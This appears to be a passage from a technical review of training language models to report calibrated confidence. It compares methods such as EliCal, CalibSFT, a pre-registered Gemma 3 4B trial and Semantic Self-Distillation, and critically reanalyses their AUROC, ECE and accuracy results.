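The losses look small partly because the averages include datasets where agreement itself ranks answers poorly. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles, sampling with Qwen2.5 7B scored only 0.554, so the readout had little room to score lower. On TriviaQA, sampling scored 0.902 and the readout 0.862. Ni and colleagues also used the familiar test sets to choose when to stop training, which makes the results on those sets slightly optimistic.

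The readout's performance barely depended on the number of samples used for each label. Cutting the samples per question from twenty to two lowered its AUROC on familiar datasets from 0.712 to 0.707, while the sampled score's AUROC fell from 0.736 to 0.680. A readout trained on two-sample labels therefore ranked answers better than the two samples did, as expected from the averaging argument behind BASC.

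Adding the 1,000 correctness labels raised the average for Qwen2.5 7B from 0.712 to 0.844 on familiar datasets and from 0.697 to 0.845 on the others. Training on the same labels without the agreement stage gave only 0.734 and 0.773. Training on correctness labels for all 568,000 questions reached about 0.86 on both, so the agreement stage replaced nearly all of those labels.

Most of the improvement came on datasets where agreement had predicted correctness poorly. AUROC rose from 0.544 to 0.821 on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 0.621 to 0.843 on ParaRel, but only from 0.862 to 0.875 on TriviaQA. ParaRel builds its questions from templates, and Seo and colleagues had found that much of a probe's success there came from recognising the subject of the question. Some of EliCal's gain may also come from this. On MMLU, whose multiple-choice format differs from the training questions, the two-stage readout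 still beat one trained on all the correctness labels, so the first stage's benefit was not entirely specific to ParaRel's templates.

| Method | Weights trained | Labels | Output | Own teacher's AUROC reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Calibration | Adapters that also affect the answers | Weighted agreement | Probability of "Yes" | No |
| Uncertainty Distillation | The answering model, or adapters on it | Agreement and 20,000 known answers | One of five phrases | No |
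| EliCal | Adapters and a linear output, base model frozen | Agreement and 1,000 known answers | A number, before the answer | Yes, for the first stage |

### Token probability or written percentage

The probability of "Yes" can take any value between 0 and 1, so two answers almost never tie. Written percentages are much coarser in practice. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on three datasets and found that the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of all confidences on a 0–100 scale. A 0–20 scale separated right answers from wrong ones more efficiently.

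A tie between a correct and a wrong answer counts as only half a correct ranking in AUROC. Suppose a model writes 95% after every correct answer and after 80% of its wrong ones, and a lower figure after the other 20%. Each correct answer then ranks above 20% of the wrong ones and ties with the rest, so the AUROC is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines why this concentration survives training. It calls the distribution of written confidences before reinforcement learning the confidence prior. For Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B, fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers clustered at the same high values as correct ones.

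In reinforcement learning, the model writes a confidence, receives a reward that is higher when the figure is closer to the outcome, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high reward. Let πᵢ be the probability of writing the value i, uᵢ its expected reward and J the average reward over all values. The push on that value's score inside the model is

πᵢ (uᵢ − J)

For example, an answer might have a 30% chance of being correct, while the model writes 95% nearly every time and 30% once in a hundred. With a squared-error reward, writing 30% earns about 0.42 more than the average reward, but the expected gradient on the logit for 30% is only 0.01 × 0.42, or about 0.004. The model learns little from the right value because it rarely samples it. In supervised fine-tuning with 30% as the target, the corresponding gradient is 1 − πᵢ, or 0.99, where πᵢ is the model's probability of writing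 30%.

Wang and colleagues therefore add a supervised stage, CalibSFT, before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses per question and label each response with the average of the question's success rate and the response's correctness (1 or 0). If the success rate is 0.6, correct responses get 0.8 and wrong ones get 0.3. They then draw equal numbers of responses for each label, because 61% of the raw labels are exactly 0 or 1.

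On eight sets of mathematics problems, reinforcement learning alone raised the AUROC of Qwen3 8B from 0.719 to 0.824, and adding CalibSFT first raised it to 0.863. The concentrated prior therefore limits the gains from reinforcement learning but does not prevent them. CalibSFT alone raised AUROC to 0.799 in mathematics. On eight general reasoning datasets, it cut ECE from 0.469 to 0.255 but also lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612, which means that the model's confidence on unfamiliar questions became more realistic overall but less useful for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

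After both stages, AUROC in mathematics rose as the scale became finer, from 0.796 with three words (low, medium and high) to 0.841 with whole numbers from 0 to 9, 0.861 with steps of 0.05 and 0.863 with steps of 0.01. About twenty levels give nearly all of the benefit, provided the model uses them.

All of these labels require an answer key. Training a model to write its agreement rate, as in the pre-registered trial on Gemma 3 4B in the next section, also makes noisy labels a problem. A squared-error loss on the probability of "Yes" trains the model to output the average label for similar inputs. When the model writes a number as tokens, the usual cross-entropy loss instead teaches it how often each number occurs as a label, and greedy decoding picks the most frequent one. Suppose answers with a self-consistency of 0.7 are each labeled from a single comparison. Seven in ten labels are 100%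 and the rest are 0%, so the model learns to write 100%. Single-comparison labels would therefore fail here, although they suffice for BASC and EliCal. Developers who want written percentages need many samples per question, or they can train a probe on the noisy labels and use its predictions as targets. If token probabilities are available at deployment, averaging the possible numbers weighted by their probabilities also solves the problem and gives a continuous score.

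### Keeping the answers unchanged

Fine-tuning can make the model's answers less accurate if the training data includes wrong answers. These give the model examples of low confidence, but they also teach it to answer incorrectly. Hager and colleagues varied the number of wrong answers per question in the training data of a small model. Increasing the number from zero to three raised AUROC from 0.723 to 0.757 but lowered accuracy from 52.9% to 44.7%. Their larger models were trained on at most one wrong answer per question and still lost between 0.9 and 8.1 points of accuracy compared with the same models before fine-tuning.

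Self-Calibration has the opposite effect on accuracy, at least on average, because it trains the model on answers that most samples support. Without an answer key, however, it can't exclude errors that the model repeats in nearly every sample, and training makes these errors even more likely. Training also makes the confidence labels out of date. If an answer appeared in 80% of samples before training and appears in 95% afterwards, its label of 0.8 is now too low.

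The confidence loss alone can change a model's answers when the answers and the reported confidence depend on the same weights. In one ablation, Huang and colleagues replaced the SmoothL1 loss with squared error, and accuracy on a counting task fell from 65.9% to 56.5%. If they used the usual form of SmoothL1, this change would only have doubled the weight of the confidence loss, because SmoothL1 is half the squared error for gaps up to 1, the largest possible gap between two probabilities.

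CalibSFT avoids training the model to repeat its errors by training the reasoning and answer tokens only on correct responses. It trains the confidence tokens on all responses, so the model still learns to report low confidence when it is wrong. Accuracy fell from 59.3% to 58.5% in mathematics and rose from 45.4% to 46.4% in other domains. A developer without an answer key can train only the confidence tokens, though this may still change the answers because the same weights produce both.

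Separate weights protect the model's answers more firmly. The system can switch off adapters like EliCal's while the model answers, which leaves the answers unchanged. It then has to process the question again with the adapters on, because they alter the hidden states. To estimate confidence in a finished answer, it would also have to reprocess the answer, but a single forward pass can process all the tokens at once. Applying the adapters only to the tokens of the follow-up question would avoid this reprocessing, because the stored computations for the question and answer would remain valid.

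When fine-tuning changes the model's answers, AUROC can change because the new errors are easier or harder to detect, as well as because the confidence estimates have changed. A cleaner test has both models score the same set of answers, as Huang and colleagues did in their voting experiment. Developers should also sample new answers from the fine-tuned model on held-out questions, because the original labels measure the old model's agreement rate.

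## A pre-registered failure and its repair on Gemma 3 4B

A model can learn to write low confidence only if its training data contain examples of it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested a procedure that accidentally removed nearly all of those examples. Cacioli had pre-registered the experiment by publicly filing its hypotheses, methods and decision rules in advance. The registered version made the model's stated confidence slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. An unplanned change to the training set then raised AUROC, a measure of that separation, from 0.554 to 0.774.

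### The registered experiment

Small models often state nearly the same confidence after every answer. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), Cacioli gave 524 trivia questions to seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. On average, 91.7% of their stated confidences were 95% or higher, and two models never went below 50%. Asking for one of ten verbal categories instead of a percentage didn't help, because five of the models then got fewer than 5% of the questions right.

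Gemma 3 4B started out the same way. It stated a confidence of at least 95% for 97.7% of its answers, although only 57.2% of the answers were correct.

To make the labels, Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions at temperature 0.7 and counted the correct ones. No correct answers gave a label of 5%, one gave 15%, two gave 25%, and so on up to 90% for nine and 95% for ten. Each training example contained a question, the model's most common answer and the label. Cacioli trained LoRA adapters on these examples, so the model learned to write both the answer and the confidence. He then tested the model on another 1,000 TriviaQA questions.

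As a control, Cacioli trained a second copy of the model with the labels shuffled among the questions. The training data had the same answers and the same mix of percentages, but the labels were unrelated to the questions. If this copy had also improved, practice with the answer format would have been a likely explanation.

The registered plan also excluded every question whose most common answer was wrong, so that the model would not learn wrong answers. This precaution was reasonable because Hager and colleagues had found that wrong answers in the training data lower accuracy.

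### How the filter removed the low labels

Gemma usually got a question right in all ten samples or in none. The filter therefore had a drastic effect on the labels:

| Correct samples | Label | Questions before the filter | Questions after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 963 | 963 |
| 1 to 9 | 15% to 90% | 308 | 144 |
| 0 | 5% | 729 | 0 |
| All | | 2,000 | 1,107 |

If none of the samples is correct, the most common answer can't be correct either, so the filter removed every 5% label. Of the questions that remained, 87% had the label 95%. Cacioli calls this a label-entropy collapse. The entropy of the labels fell from 1.0–1.3 nats to 0.4–0.7 nats, depending on how the middle counts were distributed. This is somewhat higher than the "near-zero" entropy Cacioli describes, but low enough to cause the failure. A model that writes its most probable number will write 95% unless it can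 identify a group of questions where another label is more common, and the filter left few such groups.

After training, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and the share of answers with at least 95% confidence rose to 98.4%. The 95% interval for the change in AUROC was −0.077 to −0.027, so the decline is unlikely to be due to chance. The registered decision tree had five possible outcomes, and this result led to "Stop".

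Filtering out low-confidence examples does not guarantee failure, although Cacioli concludes that it does. Wang and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3 8B only on correct responses and still raised its AUROC in mathematics from 0.719 to 0.776. Training the confidence on wrong responses as well raised it only a little further, to 0.799. Their labels for correct responses still ranged from about 0.5 to 1 and were balanced, so the model could learn to distinguish hard questions from easy ones without very low labels. Cacioli's filtered set had little of this variation and was not balanced.

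### Training on all 2,000 questions

For the repair, Cacioli removed the filter and kept the other settings the same. The table compares the results on the 1,000 test questions.

| | Untrained | With filter | Without filter | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.554 | 0.509 | 0.774 | 0.501 |
| Accuracy | 57.2% | 49.6% | 49.7% | Not reported |
| Confidence of 95% or more | 97.7% | 98.4% | 49.8% | Not reported |

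The repaired readout also did better than the entropy of the untrained model's first answer token, which had an AUROC of 0.701.

Cacioli presents the repair as exploratory because it came after the registered result, and it used one model and one random seed. The gain is large, but its exact size is unclear. The paper reports a paired improvement of 0.168, with an interval from 0.132 to 0.203, but the AUROCs in the table differ by 0.220, which is outside that interval. The paired calculation may have used only questions where both models stated a readable confidence, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

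The shuffled control makes format practice an unlikely explanation, but it can't show what the model learned to recognise. Nothing in a question predicts a shuffled label, so a model can do no better than write the most common label every time, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Real labels may be partly predictable from a question's topic or wording, as Seo and colleagues found for correctness labels. Cacioli acknowledges that Gemma may have learned surface features of questions it always or never gets right. Consistent with this, ranking did not clearly improve among questions of similar difficulty, and AUROC fell by 0.233 for those with four to seven correct samples.

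### A readout with two levels

The repaired model could write any percentage, but it almost always wrote 5% or 95%. Cacioli gives the size and accuracy of each group, from which one can work out the number of correct and wrong answers:

| Stated confidence | Correct | Wrong | All | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 384 | 114 | 498 | 77.1% |
| 5% | 110 | 384 | 494 | 22.3% |
| Both | 494 | 498 | 992 | 49.8% |

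The true-positive rate, or the share of correct answers with high confidence, is 384/494, or 0.777. The false-positive rate, or the share of wrong answers with high confidence, is 114/498, or 0.229. For a score with only two values,

AUROC = (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2 = (1 + 0.777 − 0.229) / 2 = 0.774

This matches the reported figure, so the two groups account for essentially all of the readout's discrimination. In 60% of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, the correct answer has the higher confidence. The two are tied in 35% of pairs, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 5%.

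A readout like this gives a system only one useful threshold. If the system withholds the answers marked 5%, it returns 498 answers, 77% of them correct. A user who needs 90% accuracy can't get it by raising the threshold, because all the remaining answers have the same score.

The two percentages are also too extreme. Each is off by about 18 points, which gives an ECE of roughly 0.18, compared with at least 0.35 for the untrained model. Replacing 95% with 77% and 5% with 22% would correct this on similar questions without changing the ranking.

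Cacioli also applied a validity screen that splits confidence at 50% and checks how often wrong answers get high confidence and correct answers get low confidence. It rated the untrained model "Invalid" and the repaired one "Indeterminate". The "Indeterminate" rating doesn't follow from the rules in the saturation study. Under those rules, the counts above pass every threshold, though the model fails automatically if it wrote only two distinct values. The rating probably comes from a different version of the screen, so it adds little to the counts.

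The output is so coarse because only 15.4% of the training questions had a label between the extremes, and those labels took just nine values. Wang and colleagues saw the same effect in mathematics. When they trained on the raw labels, 76% of the model's confidences were at the extremes of the scale, compared with 14% after balancing. Balancing gives users more thresholds to choose from, but it doesn't necessarily improve the ranking, since the unbalanced version had a slightly higher AUROC (0.817 against 0.799).

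In a follow-up, *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026), Cacioli obtained a graded score from the probabilities of the confidence tokens. This score worked even where the model's written confidence figure failed.

### Lower accuracy on trivia

The repaired model's accuracy on TriviaQA was 7.5 points lower than the untrained model's. The cause is more likely to be something common to both the repaired and filtered runs, such as the learning rate or the short answer format, than the 893 wrong answers in the repaired model's training data. The filtered version trained only on correct answers, and its accuracy still fell by 7.6 points.

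Because the answers changed, some of the AUROC improvement may have come from errors that are easier to detect. Cacioli argues that the shuffled control partly rules this out, because the control had the same training and gained no discrimination. But the paper doesn't report the control's accuracy on TriviaQA, and a model that states nearly constant confidence has an AUROC of about 0.5 however easy its errors are to detect.

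Cacioli suggests training the model to reproduce its original greedy answers and add a confidence to each. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025), which also uses success-rate labels, instead computes the loss only on the confidence tokens. This avoids training on wrong answers but doesn't protect the model's accuracy. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on confidence tokens alone, its math accuracy fell from 59.3% to 43.6%.

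### The jump on MMLU

Cacioli also tested the models on 498 MMLU questions, which differ from the training questions in subject and format. The repaired model's accuracy was 77.4%, compared with 54.2% for the untrained model and 56.1% for the shuffled control. AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616, while the control's was 0.523. Cacioli attributes the accuracy gain to the confidence labels, because the control did not improve.

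The three models wrote their answers in different formats, so Cacioli used a separate parser for each. The untrained model wrote "Answer: C", and its parser read all 498 responses. The repaired model wrote a lower-case letter followed by the option's text, and its parser read 470. The control wrote long explanations, and its parser read only 66.

The reported percentages correspond to 364 correct answers out of 470 and 37 out of 66, so they leave out the responses that the parsers could not read. Counting unread responses as wrong would reduce accuracy to 73.1% for the repaired model, which is still a large gain, and to 7.4% for the control. If all the unread responses were correct, the control's accuracy would be 94%. The control therefore can't show that accuracy stayed at the baseline, or that the labels caused the repaired model's gain.

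A gain of about 20 points from fine-tuning on 2,000 trivia questions would be surprising. Cacioli checked the untrained model's parser against all its responses and found no mismatches, but doesn't describe a similar check for the other models, so a parser that accepts wrong answers could still explain the gain. A shorter format that leaves the model less room for mistakes could also explain it.

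Evidence from other models also makes it less likely that the labels affect accuracy. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3 14B on trivia answers from the reasoning version, once with new confidence labels and once with the reasoning version's original, overconfident ones. Accuracy was 74.9% with the new labels and 74.7% with the original ones.

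### Why the teacher scored 0.999

Cacioli reports that the ten-sample signal had an AUROC of 0.999 on the test questions and describes the repaired model's 0.774 as a compression loss of about 22.5%. (That percentage is measured from an AUROC of 0, although chance is 0.5.) The signal is the share of the model's ten samples that were correct, so computing it requires an answer key, which no system has for a live question. The paper nevertheless calls the signal self-consistency and says that the labels come from the model's own samples instead of an external source of correct answers.

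When a model gets most questions either always right or always wrong, its success rate on each question separates correct from wrong samples with an AUROC close to 1. The AUROC is about 0.995 if the test questions have the same mix as the training questions, with those that got one to nine correct samples in ten spread evenly across those counts. Such a high score is almost automatic because the success rate is calculated using the answer key, and a question with no correct samples in ten is very unlikely to get a correct answer on the next attempt.

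Agreement doesn't have this advantage, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer in every sample. The paper doesn't report how well agreement ranks Gemma's answers. In the TriviaQA tests of other models by Meyer and colleagues and by Ni and colleagues, its AUROC was between 0.765 and 0.902. If its AUROC on Gemma is in that range, the repaired readout may have lost much less, or nothing, relative to a usable signal.

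The 0.774 is still valid, since developers can use known answers in training, but it should be compared with other methods that use them. Cacioli also trained linear probes on the unmodified model's hidden states, using the same 2,000 questions. A probe on a middle layer at the last token of the answer reached an AUROC of 0.837, and one on the last layer reached 0.805. The higher figure is slightly optimistic because it is the best of six probes on the test questions, but both are above 0.774. A probe also leaves the model's accuracy at 57.2%. Anyone who can fine-tune Gemma can also read its hidden states, so for a developer the main reason to prefer written confidence is that some users receive only text.

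### Tests on other models

There appears to be no direct replication of the Gemma experiment. In *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, Cacioli responded to the probe's advantage by using its scores as labels instead of counts of correct samples. The study covered eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. For models of up to 32 billion, written confidence recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's discrimination. Over six random seeds per model, AUROC averaged 0.836 for Llama 8B, 0.801 for Qwen 7B and 0.771 for Mistral 7B, with a spread of 0.01 to 0.02. If Gemma varies as little between seeds, that variation can't explain a rise from 0.554 to 0.774.

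Xi and colleagues ran the closest independent test. They compared success-rate labels with agreement labels, which need no answer key. They sampled TriviaQA responses from two reasoning models, attached different confidence labels, fine-tuned the base version of each model on 10,000 of the responses, and averaged the results over three seeds. The table shows the AUROC of written confidence on new TriviaQA questions.

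| Model | Original reasoning model | Success-rate labels | Agreement labels | Probe labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.825 | 0.878 | 0.876 | 0.928 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.669 | 0.826 | 0.809 | 0.887 |

Agreement labels did almost as well as success rates, so Cacioli's repair might also work without an answer key. But the comparison still depended partly on the key, because the shared procedure for selecting training responses used a probe trained on correctness.

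The fine-tuned models were also more accurate than the original reasoning models, by about two points for Qwen and three for Ministral, mainly because Xi and colleagues had started from the base versions. When they instead trained the reasoning models on probe labels, Qwen's accuracy stayed at 72.9% and Ministral's fell from 66.4% to 64.4%. This kind of training therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy as much as it did for Gemma.

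A model can fail to learn low labels even when its training set includes them. Xi and colleagues examined 1,000 of Qwen's training questions, including 104 that it had answered correctly less than 5% of the time. On those 104, the confidence stated by the version fine-tuned on success rates still differed from the label by 27 points on average, compared with 14 points for the version fine-tuned on probe labels.

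## Distilling the whole distribution of answers

Every readout described so far gives one number for a question or an answer, but the sampled answers contain more information. In the example of Australia's capital, neither the semantic entropy nor Canberra's self-consistency shows that Sydney is the main alternative. A readout that reproduced the whole distribution would give both numbers and the support for any other answer. Researchers have tried this for numerical predictions, short factual answers and complete solutions to mathematics problems.

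### Ensembles of image classifiers

The idea comes from research on ensembles, which are sets of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. Standard distillation trains one network to reproduce the ensemble's average prediction, which loses information about how much the networks disagree. Suppose an ensemble has to classify an image as a cat or a dog. If every network gives both options a probability of 0.5, the image is probably ambiguous. If half the networks give "cat" a probability of 1 and the other half give "dog" a probability of 1, the average is also 0.5, but this time it's because the networks haven't learned enough to classify the image.

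Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (*Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, 2019) measured the disagreement as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. This is 0 for the ambiguous image and ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for the other image. To preserve this difference, they trained a student to output a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities with one positive parameter α for each class. The average probability of a class is its α divided by the sum of all the αs, and a larger sum means closer agreement. Parameters of 50 and 50 describe networks that all give probabilities near 0.5, while 0.1 and 0.1 describe networks that are nearly certain but evenly split. Training maximises the average log-density that the Dirichlet distribution assigns to the individual networks' predictions.

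In one test, Malinin and colleagues used ensembles of 100 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 kinds of images, and checked whether uncertainty could separate its images from those of an unfamiliar dataset. The ensemble's disagreement had an AUROC of 0.884. A student trained only on the average prediction scored 0.738, and the Dirichlet student scored 0.838. When they also trained the students on the ensemble's predictions for images from a third dataset, the scores rose to 0.806 and 0.865. Including unfamiliar inputs in the training set therefore helps a student learn how the ensemble behaves on such inputs, and they don't need correct labels.

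The Dirichlet student had a much smaller advantage on familiar images. Its prediction–rejection ratio was 73.7%, compared with 73.1% for the student trained on averages and 75.0% for the ensemble. Its ECE was 4.9%, better than the other student's 8.2% but well above the ensemble's 1.2%. Malinin and colleagues suggest that an ensemble's predictions can form shapes that a Dirichlet distribution can't match, which makes the student spread its probability too widely.

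*Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) makes the same comparison in language models and reports mixed results. Dirichlet students had a lower calibration error when the teacher was an ensemble of prompts, but students trained on averages were still competitive, especially with a different Bayesian teacher.

Repeated answers from one language model all come from the same weights, unlike answers from an ensemble. They are samples from a single distribution, so a student has to preserve the alternative answers rather than disagreement between networks.

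### Numerical answers

Numbers are the easiest case, because a few quantiles can summarise their distribution. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, gave Llama 2 7B sequences of numbers and sampled 100 predictions of the next value in each. They then trained a probe, in this case a small neural network, to predict seven quantiles of those samples from the hidden states at the end of the sequence. For a quantile level τ, a sample y and a predicted quantile q, the loss is

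max(τ(y − q), (1 − τ)(q − y))

At τ = 0.95, the loss is 0.95 for a prediction that is one unit too low and 0.05 for one that is one unit too high. The average loss is therefore smallest when 95% of the samples lie below q. The probe predicts the power of ten separately, because otherwise the largest numbers would dominate the training.

On new synthetic sequences, the predicted 90% intervals contained between 90.5% and 91.3% of the model's samples. On real data, this coverage was 88.5% for a probe trained on similar series. It fell to 82.1% on collections left out of the training data, and to 67.7% when the probe was trained only on synthetic sequences.

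These figures measure agreement with the model's own samples, so the true next value may fall outside the intervals more often than the samples do. Piskorz and colleagues also compared point predictions with the true values on one of the synthetic datasets. The probe's estimate of the mean was about as accurate as the average of 20 to 25 samples.

### Semantic Self-Distillation

Text answers have no natural order, so quantiles don't apply. Semantic Self-Distillation (SSD), which Phillips and colleagues published at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2026, describes the distribution in embedding space instead. The procedure has four steps:

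1. Save the hidden state h at the last token of each of 4,000 training questions, taken from one layer.
2. Sample 32 answers to each question at a temperature of 1.
3. Convert each answer into an embedding, and keep only the 16 directions in which the embeddings vary most.
4. Train a small network to predict, from h alone, where in this 16-dimensional space the answers will fall.

The network's output is a mixture of up to ten Gaussians, or bell-shaped clusters:

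q(z | h) = Σ πₖ(h) N(z; μₖ(h), σₖ²(h))

Here z is a point in the embedding space, and cluster k has a weight πₖ, a centre μₖ and a spread σₖ in each direction. For the question about Australia's capital, a good student would place clusters with weights of about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 around the embeddings of Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne. Training maximises the average log-density of the sampled answers,

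Σ(x) (1/32) Σ(s) ln q(zₛ | h(x))

where the outer sum runs over questions and the inner one over the 32 answers. The student loses heavily if it assigns almost no density to a place where an answer falls, so it has to cover the less common answers too.

These training targets do not require grouping the answers. However, Phillips and colleagues chose the layer by testing which one best predicted semantic entropy, so the published procedure still uses some entailment judgements.

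### A closed-form entropy

To turn the mixture into an uncertainty score, SSD uses the order-2 Rényi entropy,

H₂ = − ln ∫ q(z | h)² dz

For separate answers, the integral becomes the probability that two independent draws give the same answer. In the Australian example, that probability is 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54, which gives an entropy of 0.62 nats, compared with 0.80 for the usual Shannon entropy.

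Shannon entropy generally has no exact formula for a mixture of Gaussians, so calculating it would require sampling or an approximation. The Rényi version has one because the product of two Gaussians integrates to another Gaussian density:

H₂ = − ln Σᵢ Σⱼ πᵢ πⱼ N(μᵢ; μⱼ, σᵢ² + σⱼ²)

With ten clusters, this is a sum of 100 terms, which takes almost no time to compute.

The formula treats similar meanings as partly the same. For example, two clusters in one dimension with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, have an entropy of 1.12 if their centres are three units apart. If the centres are one unit apart, the clusters overlap and the entropy is 0.88. Beyond three units, the entropy barely changes because the clusters no longer overlap.

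The sampled signal, by contrast, keeps growing as the clusters move apart. Phillips and colleagues call it teacher dispersion and define it as the standard deviation of the 32 embeddings. The student's score is therefore a different statistic from the teacher's, and it is predicted rather than measured. Because of these differences, the student could rank answers better than its teacher.

### Seven models compared

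Phillips and colleagues tested SSD on seven models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from a version of MMLU without the answer options. Qwen3 8B judged whether each model's answer was correct. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers. All three single-pass methods read the hidden state before the model answers.

| Score | Samples per live question | TriviaQA | MMLU |
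|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 32 | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Teacher dispersion | 32 | 0.699 | 0.647 |
| SSD student | 0 | 0.708 | 0.623 |
| Entropy-trained probe | 0 | 0.759 | 0.628 |
| Correctness-trained probe | 0 | 0.771 | 0.679 |

The student slightly outperformed its teacher on TriviaQA, where it did better for four of the seven models, but on MMLU it did better for only one. Phillips and colleagues attribute part of its success to smoothing, because teacher dispersion is zero for every question on which all 32 samples agree, while the student can give those questions different risks.

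However, modelling the full distribution did not help with deciding when to trust an answer. The entropy-trained probe, a simpler readout, beat the student for all seven models on TriviaQA and was about equal on MMLU.

The near tie between student and teacher also depends on reducing the embeddings to 16 dimensions. This makes the student's task easier but weakens the teacher by discarding information it could use. The next table shows the TriviaQA averages with more dimensions.

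| Dimensions | Teacher dispersion | SSD student |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.699 | 0.708 |
| 32 | 0.724 | 0.706 |
| 64 | 0.747 | 0.701 |
| 128 | 0.757 | 0.703 |

With each at its best setting, the teacher outperforms the student, 0.757 to 0.708. Phillips and colleagues expect larger training sets to help the student in higher dimensions, but they used the same 4,000 questions throughout.

The student's figures are probably optimistic too, because Phillips and colleagues report results for the network size and number of clusters that gave each model its highest AUROC. Across all the settings they tried, the average on TriviaQA was only about 0.66. A developer who can't use the test questions to choose a setting should expect a result between that average and the reported figure.

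More complex students performed little better. Increasing the number of clusters from one to ten raised the average AUROC from 0.648 to 0.666, and larger networks did no better than small ones. The highest score for any model on TriviaQA, 0.748 for Ministral 8B, came from a student with a single cluster, which can't represent separate answers. Students that tracked the teacher's dispersion more closely detected errors better, so Phillips and colleagues suspect that performance is limited by the information in the single hidden state the student receives. Giving the student three layers instead of one raised the average over settings from 0.721 to 0.739 for Ministral 8B, but lowered it from 0.660 to 0.628 for Qwen3 4B, possibly because of overfitting.

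They also tested three of the students on the dataset not used to train them. Average AUROC was 0.04 lower on TriviaQA and 0.05 lower on MMLU than for students trained and tested on the same dataset. The drop on MMLU, from 0.641 to 0.588, removed more than a third of the margin over chance.

### Scoring particular answers

A predicted distribution should have an advantage over other readouts that use only the question, because it can score any proposed answer by the density at that answer's embedding. For a question about Australia's capital, it could in principle rate Canberra above Sydney before the model has written either.

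Phillips and colleagues first tested whether the density could distinguish a model's answer to a question from its answer to a random other question. AUROC was between 0.895 and 0.989 across the models and datasets. Students tested on the dataset they had not trained on still scored 0.75 to 0.84. This could help detect a cached answer attached to the wrong question, or a retrieved passage unrelated to the question. But random answers are usually about a different subject, and Phillips and colleagues did not compare the student with a simpler check, such as the similarity between the question and answer embeddings.

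The density was much worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC ranged from 0.557 to 0.616 on TriviaQA and from 0.519 to 0.576 on MMLU, so the entropy of the same distribution predicted errors better. This is plausibly because wrong answers tend to be the same kind of thing as the correct answer. For example, Sydney and Canberra are both Australian cities, so their embeddings are likely to be close together, especially after being reduced to 32 dimensions, as they were in this test.

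A multiple-choice test gave a similar result. The student picked the MMLU option with the highest density out of four and was right 29% to 36% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% for guessing. The models themselves answered 36% to 55% of the questions correctly without seeing the options. SSD can therefore identify the region where an answer should lie, but it locates the correct answer within that region only slightly better than chance.

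### Several solutions in one output

*Dist²ill*, which Zhao and colleagues released in 2025 and revised in 2026, trains the language model to write out the alternative answers, so it doesn't need embeddings. The model's output contains several reasoning paths, each ending in a different answer and a special marker. A small added network takes the hidden state at the marker as input and outputs the probabilities.

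To make the training data, Zhao and colleagues sample solutions from the model itself, group those with the same final answer, and calculate each answer's share. They keep the most frequent answers, pick one solution at random for each, and add a category called "others" for the remaining probability. With the ten answers about Australia's capital, the training text would contain one path to each of the three cities, with target probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A GPT model first shortens the solutions and puts the final answers in a standard form. The loss is

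L = L(text) + λ × (− Σ πₖ ln π̂ₖ)

where L(text) is the usual loss for generating the training text, πₖ is an answer's share of the samples and π̂ₖ is the predicted probability. The weight λ starts at zero, so the model learns the format before it learns the probabilities. Since the probabilities come from a separate network, noisy labels do less harm than they do with written percentages.

With only three samples per problem, the labels overstate the leading answer's share on average, and averaging over many problems doesn't remove the error. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time. In a quarter of cases all three samples agree and the leader's share is 1. Otherwise it is 2/3, so the average label for the leader is 0.75 instead of 0.5. BASC avoids this because it fixes the first answer before checking whether another one agrees, whereas the first label in *Dist²ill* always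 belongs to the answer that was sampled most often. The model also can't learn to use "others" from three samples, because the three listed paths already cover every sampled answer.

The table gives results in per cent for Qwen3 8B with its thinking mode switched off. ECE is calculated for the answer with the highest probability. Pass@3 is the share of problems for which at least one of up to three answers is correct. AIME here combines the 2024 and 2025 competitions and has only 60 problems.

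| Method | Calls | ECE, MATH-500 | ECE, AIME | Pass@3, MATH-500 | Pass@3, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 1 | 15.40 | 76.77 | 84.6 | 23.3 |
| Prompting for several answers | 1 | 20.21 | 74.04 | 78.2 | 18.3 |
| Dist²ill | 1 | 8.13 | 28.11 | 82.8 | 20.0 |
| Repeated sampling | 3 | 9.54 | 34.13 | 85.4 | 26.7 |
| Repeated sampling | 100 | 4.31 | 11.93 | 90.0 | 48.3 |

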